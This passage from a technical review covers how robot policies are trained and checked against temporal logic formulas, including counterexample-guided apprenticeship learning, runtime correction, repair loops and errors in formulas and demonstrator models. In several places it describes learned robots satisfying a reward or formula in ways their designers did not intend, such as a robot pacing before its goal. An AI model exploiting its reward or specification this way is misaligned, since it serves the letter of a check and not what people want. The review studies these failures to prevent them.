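Another option is to divide the formula instead of enriching the reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe DIRL, which turns the formula into a graph whose edges are small tasks, such as "get from A to the upper corner without touching an obstacle". It trains a policy for each edge, estimates how often that policy succeeds, and looks for the path with the highest product of success rates. In their warehouse example, the robot has to pass one of two corners on its way to B, but only one corner connects directly to B. Ordinary training may reward both corners equally and get stuck at the wrong one. DIRL doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, but on a simulated pick-and-place task it outperformed earlier methods with fewer than 400,000 samples.

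The rewards in the robot experiments of Puranic, Atasever and their colleagues use weighted sums, averages of robustness and bonuses for partial progress. These were chosen to make learning faster, and there is no proof that their optimal policies satisfy the formula. The theorem of Yang and colleagues does not explain the missing guarantee, because the STL requirements in these experiments mostly cover a single episode of limited length.

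### "We just empirically verify"

Puranic and colleagues concede in a footnote that verification would be ideal and that they "just empirically verify". They describe their training algorithm as having verification in the loop, but it evaluates the current run, as a monitor would, and doesn't examine runs that the robot hasn't made.

The empirical check is complete on their grids because a deterministic policy has only one possible run when movement is exact and the starting cell is fixed. Their later work used simulated arms, doors and vehicles with varied starting positions, so a success rate of 96% or 100% over a set of tests supports only a statistical conclusion.

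Manganaris and colleagues point out that rewards and demonstrations come without guarantees and can lead to unsafe behaviour, for instance when a robot collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Deriving the reward from a formula makes the designer's intention explicit, but the robot can still collect reward in unintended ways, as the robot that paces in front of its goal shows. Verifying the finished policy doesn't depend on claims about ranking, optimality and training, because it compares the robot's behaviour with the formula directly.

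If verification produces a counterexample, an engineer can use the three claims to locate the fault. The engineer first compares the reward of the violating run with that of a satisfying one. If the violating run earns more, the weights or penalties need to change. If it earns less, the engineer can solve a small version of the task exactly, with known probabilities, and check whether the optimal policy satisfies the formula. If it does not, more training would only bring the robot closer to the wrong behaviour. If it does, the reward may be sound, and longer training or better exploration is worth trying.

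## Using the formula to correct a policy during learning and execution

A learning algorithm can also use a counterexample without an engineer in between. In counterexample-guided learning, a learner proposes a policy, a verifier checks it against the formula, and the learner adds each violation to its data before proposing another policy. The idea comes from program synthesis, where a checker rejects a candidate program by giving an input that the program handles wrongly. It suits learning from demonstration because a verifier can supply the failures that demonstrations lack.

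### PCTL: limits on the probability of a violation

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, put such a loop around the apprenticeship learning algorithm of Abbeel and Ng. They wrote the safety requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, but a robot whose movements are partly random may satisfy it in some runs and violate it in others. PCTL therefore limits how probable a kind of run may be. The formula P_≤p[ψ] holds in a state if runs from that state satisfy ψ with probability at most p. Inside the brackets, one can use "next", "until" and a version of "until" with a step limit. For a robot on a grid, Zhou and Li required

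P_≤p*[true U^≤64 unsafe],

which means that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most p*.

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices. A model checker computes the probability of a violation in this chain and compares it with p*. A counterexample in PCTL is a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than p*. A single run can't show that the limit is broken, because the formula allows some bad runs. Zhou and Li look for a set with as few runs as possible.

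### Balancing imitation against safety

In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the reward of a state is ω · f(s), where f(s) lists the state's known features and ω is a list of weights with length at most 1. A policy's expected features, μ, are the average discounted totals of each feature it collects, so its expected reward is ω · μ. The expert's expected features, μ_E, are averages over the demonstrations. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and chooses the ω for which the expert's expected reward exceeds that of every candidate by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on that reward, adds it to the set and repeats until some policy's expected features are within ε of μ_E.

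Zhou and Li's version, CEGAL (counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning), checks each new policy before adding it. A policy that passes joins the set of safe candidates. One that fails contributes a counterexample, and the algorithm computes the expected features μ_cex of the runs in it. The next ω maximises the smallest value, over all safe candidates π and π′ and all counterexamples, of

ω · [k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_cex)].

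The part multiplied by k favours rewards under which the expert does better than the candidates. The other part favours rewards under which safe candidates do better than the recorded failures. With k = 1, only imitation counts, and CEGAL is the same as the original algorithm.

The check determines k, which starts at 1 and has a lower limit that starts at 0. When a policy fails, CEGAL moves k halfway to the lower limit, which gives safety more weight. When a policy passes, CEGAL raises the lower limit to the current k and resets k to 1, to see whether a closer imitation would also pass. It stops if a safe policy comes within ε of the expert. It also stops if a policy fails when k has almost reached its lower limit, and then returns the safe candidate closest to the expert. The user has to supply one safe policy at the start, but it doesn't have to be useful, and on the grid, standing still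 is enough.

### One round on a small Markov chain

Suppose a robot can reach its goal over a ledge or through a door. At each step on the ledge, it reaches the goal with probability 0.4, falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on the ledge. The door leads to the goal and is open 70% of the time. If it is closed, the run ends. The requirement P_≤0.1[true U fall] means that the probability of ever falling must be at most 0.1. The two features are reaching the goal and falling. Without discounting, a policy's expected features are the probabilities of these two events.

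The expert crossed the ledge safely in every demonstration, so μ_E = (1, 0). The initial safe policy is to stand still, which gives features (0, 0).

1. With k = 1, the best weights are ω = (1, 0), which reward only the goal. The ledge is worth 0.8 and the door 0.7, so the new policy takes the ledge.
2. The model checker solves x = 0.1 + 0.5x for the probability of falling and gets x = 0.2. This exceeds 0.1, so the policy fails.
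3. Falling at the first step on the ledge has probability 0.1, which doesn't exceed the limit. Adding the run that falls at the second step, with probability 0.05, brings the sum to 0.15. These two runs form the counterexample. Both end in a fall, so μ_cex = (0, 1).
4. CEGAL lowers k to 0.5. The expression in brackets becomes 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, −1) = (0.5, −0.5), and the best weights of length 1 are ω = (0.71, −0.71).
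5. The ledge is now worth 0.71 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42 and the door 0.71 × 0.7 = 0.49. The new policy takes the door, never falls and passes.

CEGAL then resets k to 1 and tries the ledge route again. Over the following rounds, the lower limit rises towards 0.87, the value at which the two routes are worth the same. The algorithm stops there and returns the door policy.

The demonstrations contained no falls, so the penalty for falling came entirely from the model. Because the door policy is the only optimal policy for the reward weights in step 4, the check also shows that this reward is specification-consistent on this map.

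### How much performance the limit costs

On Zhou and Li's eight-by-eight grid, the robot moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell with probability 24.6%, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations does, as if the expert had shown only safe runs. Ordinary apprenticeship learning learned the goal from them but not which cells to avoid, and its policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%. CEGAL reduced this to 19.0% when the limit was set at 20%, and to 4.2% when it was set at 5%.

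In the cart-pole task, the requirement was that the pole not lean more than 20° while the cart was more than 0.3 from the centre on the same side. Zhou and Li used 2,000 demonstrations in which the pole stayed up for the full 200 steps.

| Limit p* | Probability of violation | Average steps balanced | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary apprenticeship learning) | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
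| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |

Every policy met its limit. With a 10% limit, the robot balanced the pole for about a sixth fewer steps than without a limit, but at far lower risk. The search doesn't reliably find the best policy within the limit, however. The policy for the 10% limit also meets the 20% and 30% limits, and it is safer and balances the pole longer than the policies found for those limits. Anyone using the method should therefore try several limits and compare the results.

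On Mountain Car, the formula set speed limits near both ends of the valley. The ordinary policy broke them with probability 69.2% and took 54 steps to reach the top. When that probability was capped at 30%, it fell to 18.9% and the car took 64 steps. With a cap of 20%, it fell to 4.9%, but the car never reached the top within the 66 steps allowed. This policy still passed the check because the formula doesn't require the car to reach the top.

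Zhou and Li prove that CEGAL terminates with a policy that satisfies the formula and is at least as close to the expert as the initial safe policy. In the worst case, it returns that initial policy, which may not be useful. With the settings used in the experiments, the proof limits the number of rounds only to roughly three million, and Zhou and Li stopped after 50. For the cart-pole and the car, they had to build the MDP from sampled data. The guarantee and the violation probabilities in the table therefore apply to that MDP, while the average steps come from the simulator.

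*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) uses PCTL counterexamples but no demonstrations. Each counterexample is a small part of the MDP in which a violation is too likely. The method generates several different ones for the robot to train on.

### Asking the demonstrator about the states where the policy fails

A counterexample can also show where another demonstration is needed when the method does not infer a reward. In Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019), *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, the policy must satisfy F goal from every state in an initial set. The demonstrator is a model-predictive controller, a program that plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. It works well but is slow, so the aim is to replace it with a simple formula for the action.

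For any state, this demonstrator returns a set of acceptable actions. The planner's remaining cost V acts as a Lyapunov function, and an action is acceptable if it reduces V at least λ times as fast as the planner's action, with λ between 0 and 1. A policy that always chooses acceptable actions is certain to reach the goal, so any failed run must include a state where the policy chose an unacceptable action. The algorithm finds such a state on the counterexample, queries the demonstrator there and adds the answer to the data. DAGGER, which VIPER uses, queries the demonstrator at every state the current policy visits, whereas this method queries it only at a state that helps to explain a failure.

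The policy is a weighted sum of K chosen functions of the state, so each answer gives linear inequalities on the K weights. The learner picks weights near the middle of the remaining region, so every new answer removes at least 1/K of the region's volume. The loop must therefore end, either with a policy that passes or with a region too small to search. In the second case, the chosen functions are probably too simple. For a model of a fan-driven wing, the loop ended without a passing policy after 20 rounds when the functions included no sines or cosines of the wing's angle. It found one after 46 demonstrations once those were added.

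A policy for keeping a car in the middle of a road at constant speed needed 16 demonstrations. A policy with 136 weights that controlled four cars at once took 62 rounds and just under two hours. For comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted policies to the planner's actions by least squares, using runs from between 10 and 1,000 starting states, and found a failing run for each policy. Evidently, a small average error doesn't ensure that the policy reaches the goal.

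Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a falsifier as the verifier, so despite the paper's title, their experiments did not prove anything about the final policies. They declared a policy "likely correct" after a million random simulations and a thousand optimised searches found no failure. If the simulations were independent, their results put the failure rate below about three in a million. The method is also hard to use with human demonstrators, since few people could list all the acceptable steering commands for a state picked by a computer.

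### Adding the formula to the imitation loss

Innes and Ramamoorthy start from human demonstrations. Their network takes the starting pose and the positions of objects and outputs a dynamic movement primitive, a compact description of a movement as a pull towards an end point plus a learned correction. Training minimises

imitation loss + η · constraint loss.

The imitation loss is the average squared distance from the demonstrated path. The constraint loss resembles negated STL robustness, except that it is zero when the formula holds. Smooth versions of the minimum and maximum functions give it a usable gradient.

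Innes and Ramamoorthy state that, as the smoothing goes to zero, a loss of zero guarantees that the formula holds for that input. This isn't quite true for "until", because their loss for φ U ψ is also zero if φ holds throughout and ψ never comes true, which violates the formula in standard LTL. None of their experiments used this operator.

The guarantee covers only inputs on which the loss is zero, so they added a search for violations. For each demonstration, an adversary starts from a slightly altered input and takes ten gradient steps towards a violation, keeping every input value within 0.01 of the recorded one. The network then trains on the resulting input. They tested this with 100 demonstrations per task and 20 new inputs.

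| Requirement | Constraint loss without formula | With formula | With formula and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two points | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement comes from the formula. The search helps much only with the band, possibly because few demonstrations left the band, so ordinary training had few violations to learn from. Performance on the speed requirement hardly improves. The average losses are above zero, so some test movements may still have violated their formulas, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

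The method also worked on a physical PR-2 robot that had to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The human demonstrators, who steered the robot remotely, had often tipped the cup too early. Innes and Ramamoorthy added the rule that the cup must stay upright until it is close to the container, and the constraint loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot achieved part of this reduction by moving the cup to the container sooner, so the rule stopped applying earlier. That was harmless here, but it shows that a policy can satisfy a formula in ways the formula's author didn't intend.

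### Applying the formula only at execution

A policy trained with a formula must be retrained for each new instruction. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) train without a formula. They use one set of demonstrations to train a diffusion policy that proposes short chunks of movement and a predictor that estimates which propositions will change next after a given chunk. For instance, the predictor might learn that a certain arm movement usually ends with the light on. This prediction is useful because the robustness of "the light is on" is the same for every movement that doesn't reach the switch, however close it comes.

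The user supplies an LTL formula when the robot is already deployed, and the controller translates it into an automaton. At each decision, it performs four steps:

1. The policy proposes several chunks, 32 in the navigation experiments.
2. The predictor estimates the next set of true propositions for each chunk.
3. The controller scores each chunk by how close the automaton would then be to an accepting state.
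4. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest score, and the controller updates the automaton from what actually happened.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, each demonstration showed only a trip to one of four coloured regions. The robot still satisfied every tested instruction in every run, including sequences of five regions and a patrol of all four, which the researchers observed for two rounds. DOPPLER, the strongest competing method on the more complex formulas, had success rates of 12% to 60%. In a simulated kitchen-like scene with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, the success rate averaged 94.3% over six composite instructions, with 50 runs each. A physical UR5e arm learned from 130 demonstrations to pour from a box into either of two bowls. It then alternated between the bowls for three full cycles in all five trials, although no demonstration had shown that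 cycle.

Selecting among proposals works only if a suitable one is among them. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, required a simulated robot to keep a can within 5° of upright while moving it. The unmodified policy violated this requirement in 84% of 50 runs, and picking the best of several samples reduced that only to 82%. They used a learned model of the robot's surroundings to compute how each action affected the robustness, and adjusted the actions to increase it while the diffusion policy was generating them. Violations fell to 4%, and the robot still completed the task every time. The runtime controller for LTL has an optional step of the same kind. On three tasks with an added safety rule, this step raised the share of runs that satisfied both the task and the rule from 14% to 92.7%.

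These success rates come from tests, and the controller does not guarantee that the robot will satisfy the formula. It looks only one change of propositions ahead, so it can choose a step that seems to bring the automaton closer to acceptance but leaves the robot unable to finish. Corrections during execution also do not change the policy, so the robot has to keep spending computing time on them.

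In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) train the policy on runs that a shield has corrected, until the shield no longer has to intervene. On Mountain Car, with a speed limit at the top, the original policy took 83.8 steps and broke the limit. Retraining on the corrected runs made it safe in the tests but slower, at 89.3 steps. With a second version of the method, which also looks for safe runs as similar as possible to the original ones, the policy took 84.9 steps.

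### What repeated checking gains and costs

If an engineer checks a policy only once, at the end, a failure leaves them with a counterexample and no new policy. A correction loop uses the counterexample to rule out many bad candidates at once. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) measured this effect in software that repairs programs. Trying candidates in order took 1,094 verifier calls on average, and skipping those that failed on an earlier counterexample reduced this to about 10. Both procedures accepted the same first correct program, so the feedback didn't extend what the search could find. Likewise, if no robot policy of the chosen form satisfies the formula, more counterexamples won't help.

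Feedback matters most when the mistake comes long before the violation. The robot that brakes only within 2 metres of a wall needs a different action at 5 metres, so changing its last decision before the crash would not help. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with ReachECO, a method for policies that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each. When reachability analysis finds a possible violation, ReachECO tries other actions in the cell just before the violation. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation from there. A solver then chooses actions that satisfy all the constraints found so far and tries to stay close to the original policy.

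In a car-following task, ReachECO repaired five policies in about 19 seconds each and proved that the repaired policies never cause a collision in the model. It could use only full braking as a repair. Another method, which trained networks of a different type for 200,000 more steps using STL, produced no policy that was safe in every test. In a second driving task, the original policy had caused no violation in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't certify it until ReachECO changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells were dangerous or the verifier's bounds were too loose. The policies came from reinforcement learning, but the repair uses neither a reward nor demonstrations, so it could also be applied to policies learned by imitation.

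These methods require a model that a verifier can handle, and verification must be repeated in every round. In Zhou and Li's experiments, a round took about 1.4 seconds for a grid with 64 cells and 57 seconds for one with 4,096. ReachECO, too, has worked only on systems with few dimensions. For larger systems, researchers replace the proof in the loop with simulations or a gradient search, so the final policy's guarantee is no stronger than that check. If the check is a random test, the final policy must also be tested on new random samples.

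The loop may also never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example. A model outputs θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. The answer is θ = 1. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2, and each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest one. Every counterexample is valid, but θ never reaches 1/2. A verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would end the loop after one repair.

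Boetius and colleagues prove that using the worst violation guarantees termination for linear models and single neurons. They leave the question open for whole neural networks with bounded inputs. In their experiments, verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample usually led to faster repairs of the larger networks, because finding the worst one took more time than it saved. A practical loop therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and a fallback for when it reaches that limit. CEGAL starts with a safe policy, so it always has one to return, but a loop that starts from an unsafe policy may have only the latest failed policy to return.

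## Errors in the formula and in the model of the world

A correction loop adjusts a policy to satisfy its formula, even where the formula is wrong. Mistakes in the formula also affect proofs and inferred rewards. Both also depend on predicates, which connect the formula to sensor readings, and usually on a model or simulator of the robot and its surroundings.

### A requirement that every run satisfies

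The third requirement in the grid experiments of Puranic and colleagues is to reach the goal as fast as possible. The paper prints it as

φ₃ = F_[0,T](t ≤ T_goal),

where T is the length of the run and T_goal the length of the shortest route. As mentioned earlier, every run satisfies this formula, because t is 0 at the start. The formula never mentions the goal. Its robustness is the largest value of T_goal − t, which is T_goal for every run. A corrected version is

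φ₃′ = F_[0,T](dist(x, goal) < 1 ∧ t ≤ T_goal),

which requires the robot to be at the goal at some moment no later than T_goal. On the six-by-six grid, T_goal is 8. The totals below use the same weights as before, including 0.090 for speed.

| Run | Printed φ₃ | Corrected φ₃′ | Total with φ₃ | Total with φ₃′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow path, 8 moves | 8 | 0 | 1.630 | 0.910 |
| One step up and back, then the yellow path, 10 moves | 8 | −1 | 1.630 | 0.820 |
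| Pacing between the first two cells, 10 moves | 8 | −6 | −0.083 | −1.343 |
| Green path through red cells, 8 moves | 8 | 0 | 0.300 | −0.421 |

A verifier would prove the printed formula for any policy, even one that makes the robot pace forever. The other two requirements would still rule out the pacing robot and the green path, so the table's only wrong verdict is that the late robot passes.

The error affects the reward more. The faulty formula adds 8 × 0.090 = 0.720 to every total, which makes the late run as good as the direct one and raises the green path's total from −0.421 to 0.300. Because the green path breaks a hard requirement, the algorithm assigns that total to the red cells the path entered, so those cells would now attract the robot instead of repelling it.

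The rewards that Puranic and colleagues show do penalise obstacles, so their program probably scored the requirement differently or bounded the scores. If they used tanh to bound the scores, the green path's total would be −0.230, which is still a penalty.

Writing a formula that every system satisfies is a known mistake, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) cites work on it going back to 1994. An engineer can test for it by asking a solver for any run that violates the formula, but this finds only the extreme cases. For example, a robot satisfies ¬G epoxy by leaving the epoxy floor just once, yet the formula passes the test because a robot that never leaves the floor violates it. Formulas that are too strict are easier to notice, since good policies fail them and good demonstrations score badly.

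### Wrong predicates

If every distance a robot measures may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the robustness is also wrong by at most 10 centimetres, because STL combines the distances using minimums, maximums and changes of sign, none of which enlarges an error. A run with a measured robustness of 15 centimetres therefore satisfies the formula, while one with 5 centimetres may not. This reasoning requires a known limit on the error. Nobody had set such a limit for the tilt threshold that let Video2STL's peg fall, or for the laser readings that FEARL treats as free space when no signal returns.

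LTL has no such margin, and an automaton can make a brief error permanent. Suppose a camera wrongly reports "the robot is at A" in 1% of steps. If the robot needs ten steps to get to A, the chance of at least one false report in that time is nearly 10%. After a false report, the automaton for "A, then B" would move to "waiting for B" and stay there until the robot reached B. The robot could skip A and still get the reward, and a runtime monitor that used the same camera would accept the run.

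The meaning of a formula also depends on when the robot reads its propositions. Tumova and colleagues list three common conventions: reading them whenever one changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell, or at fixed intervals. Their example G(kitchen ⇒ X room) is meant to send the robot to the meeting room right after each visit to the kitchen. With one reading per second, a robot that spends five seconds in the kitchen violates this formula, because the reading after "kitchen" is "kitchen" again. Fixed intervals can also hide violations. A robot moving at 1 m/s can cross a half-metre strip of epoxy between two readings and appear to satisfy G ¬epoxy.

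### Wrong models

A policy that has been proved safe can still fail on the real robot if the model used in the proof is wrong. In the earlier braking example, a robot 5 metres from a wall at 3 m/s stops 2 metres short if it brakes at once, because each second of braking removes 1 m/s. On a wet floor where each second removes only 0.5 m/s, it would need 7.5 metres to stop and would hit the wall. An engineer can instead verify the policy for a range of braking strengths. The proof holds at 0.75 m/s, where the robot stops after 4.5 metres, but fails at 0.7 m/s, where it travels the full 5 metres. Choosing the range still requires knowing how slippery the floor can get.

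IRL also uses the model of the world to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. If someone driving a robot on a slippery floor brakes early, an algorithm that assumes a dry floor may infer that the driver wants to stay far from walls and include this in the reward. The robot would then keep its distance on dry floors too. Puranic and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it infers rewards without using transition probabilities, but a robot that trains on those rewards in an inaccurate simulator can still learn the wrong policy.

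### What demonstrations add to an incomplete formula

A correct formula can still leave out much of what people want. Puranic and colleagues describe their STL requirements as partial and use the demonstrations to capture the user's preferences. On the six-by-six grid, 18 of the shortest routes avoid the red cells, and a verifier would pass all of them. Someone who always demonstrates the yellow path may have a reason, such as keeping the middle of the room free. The inferred reward favours the cells on that path, so it preserves a preference that a pass-or-fail check does not capture.

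There is some evidence that people show more than they can write down. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) showed 35 people eight arrangements of coloured objects around a box, all of which followed the same twelve spatial rules. The participants then made eight arrangements of their own that followed the patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in English, and wrote them in a formal language they had just learned. On average, an algorithm recovered 92% of the twelve rules from a participant's arrangements, while the English descriptions included 61% and the formal ones 28%. The English was also ambiguous. Some participants who wrote that objects "clustered" around a corner had placed them against the walls, while others had only placed them nearby.

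The comparison favours demonstrations in two ways. A participant could copy a pattern without noticing it, and the pattern would still count as a rule they had conveyed. Participants were also new to the formal language, so experts might have done better with it. The rules concerned space, not time, but there is no obvious reason people would find temporal rules easier to write.

The main objection is that demonstrations contain mistakes, and an algorithm can't distinguish a mistake from a preference unless the formula covers it. If a demonstrator scrapes a wall that no requirement mentions, the run scores as good and the cells beside the wall receive a positive reward, as cells on a preferred route would. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's pouring task, the demonstrators often tipped the cup too early, and correcting this required an additional rule.

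Explicit feedback has the same weakness. In *CEDAR* (2026), an algorithm learned automata from counterexamples supplied by one of the researchers, who gave four to eight for each of three rules, such as "sleep at night". The paper warns that a single wrong counterexample can lead to the wrong automaton. Because only one person gave feedback, the experiment could not measure how often people would disagree.

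### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Even flawless recordings can lead to a wrong reward if the algorithm uses a wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes this problem with two functions from rewards to policies. The demonstrator has a true reward R* and behaves according to g(R*). The algorithm assumes a different function f and searches for a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). For three standard models of the demonstrator, Skalse and Abate worked out which differences between f and g are harmless, meaning that R_H has the same optimal policies as R* or, by a stricter criterion, ranks all policies in the same order.

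| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | No guarantee even without errors |
| Softmax | Any, as long as the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong degree of randomness, and others with no simple description | Wrong degree of randomness |

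The softmax model that Wen and colleagues and DISS use is therefore fairly robust to occasional slips, but not to habitual ones. If most demonstrators cut the same corner even though they would prefer not to, the best action is no longer the most frequent one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator is equally willing to use a nearby charger and to travel 100 steps to a better one. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.99, the better charger must be worth 2.7 times as much. An algorithm that assumes 0.98 would infer that it is worth 7.5 times as much. A robot trained on that reward with the correct factor of 0.99 would travel up to 201 steps to the better charger, about twice as far as the demonstrator would.

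In this example, the errors cancel if the robot also trains with 0.98, but they don't always cancel. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct optimal policies. In a second, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, whichever factor is used afterwards. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

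Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, because for softmax and maximum causal entropy they rule out any guarantee below 1. A softmax demonstrator with a slight preference for the left door over the right might choose left 50.25% of the time. A recording that shows 49.75% differs by only half a percentage point but implies the opposite preference.

These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so they don't show that typical errors are large. They also matter less if the reward only has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards might restore some guarantees if the set still contains the true reward. A temporal logic formula can limit the set, as in Wen and colleagues' method, but a wrong formula may exclude the true reward.

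### One formula for both training and checking

An engineer might build a reward from a formula, train a policy on it and then verify the policy against the same formula. A failed check shows that the reward or the training didn't produce the required behaviour, but a passed check doesn't show that the formula was right. If φ₃ is vacuous in the reward, it is also vacuous in the verifier's query, so a slow robot passes the check.

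Training a policy on a wrong formula can make the error harder to detect. Some runs satisfy the formula but not its author's intention. A policy that copies people produces such runs only by accident, because people who demonstrate a task usually act on the intention, but a policy trained to satisfy the formula will produce them whenever they are the easiest way to earn reward. A proof that a policy satisfies the formula is therefore weaker evidence that it does what people want if it was trained on that same formula. Cho and colleagues found many runs that satisfied a learned formula but violated the true one, and a second check against the learned formula would have passed all of them.

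Most of the danger may come from errors in the formula. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them.

Checks that don't depend on the formula can reveal some of these errors. The engineer can set aside some demonstrations before writing or inferring the formula. If a good demonstration later violates the formula, the formula is probably too strict. As with Video2STL's filter, successful examples can't reveal a formula that is too weak. For that, the engineer needs examples of unacceptable behaviour, and the trained policy is a convenient source. People can watch its runs and flag those that satisfy the formula but look wrong.

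Another option is for someone who hasn't seen the training formula to write the requirements for the final check. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, assesses safety separately from task success. In its tasks with lids, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 37 of 450 runs, but 33 of those successes were unsafe, which a check of task success alone would have missed. Separate authors may still overlook the same hazard, particularly if they worked from the same task description.

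### How well people judge formulas

A human reviewer could also read the formula and decide whether it matches the intention. Researchers often call temporal logic interpretable, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, 2023) found 25 papers that made such a claim and none that had tested it on people. They tested it with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

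Each participant saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification that constrained the robots' movements. For each map, they had to say whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some satisfying plans would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications in the study were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

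Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually mistook specifications that allowed a loss for valid ones, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Translating the formulas into English or presenting them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

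Hurley and colleagues tested whether having to work through examples helps people judge specifications. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". One of these groups was also told whether its runs satisfied the formula.

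| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and guessing would have scored 50%. The averages also leave out eight people who gave up. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs that participants drew did not satisfy the formula. Three winning examples are weak evidence that no losing run exists.

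Most participants in both studies were members of the public who had just learned the notation, and the games were abstract. Engineers who know their robot and have weeks to review a formula may do much better. But *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested people trained in LTL, and they made mistakes too. According to Siu and colleagues, these participants misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes ignored or added operators. They translated formulas into English fairly well but made many errors translating English into formulas, which is what people do when they write a requirement.

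Judging a single run seems to be easier than judging a formula. Participants in *Little Tricky Logic*, who judged whether a given run satisfied a formula, did better than participants in the study by Siu and colleagues, who judged whole specifications, although the first group had more training and fewer possible answers. This is a reason to let software search for revealing runs and ask people only whether those runs are acceptable. Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers runs that satisfy the formula with very little robustness, since these are likely to be borderline cases. Even a randomly chosen run might have exposed the error in the printed φ₃, which was meant to require reaching the goal fast but is satisfied by a robot that paces at the start.

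*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea while the formula is still being learned. People label runs and answer questions in plain language, and never have to read a formula. Their answers can still be wrong, but they are judging behaviour, which they understand better than notation.
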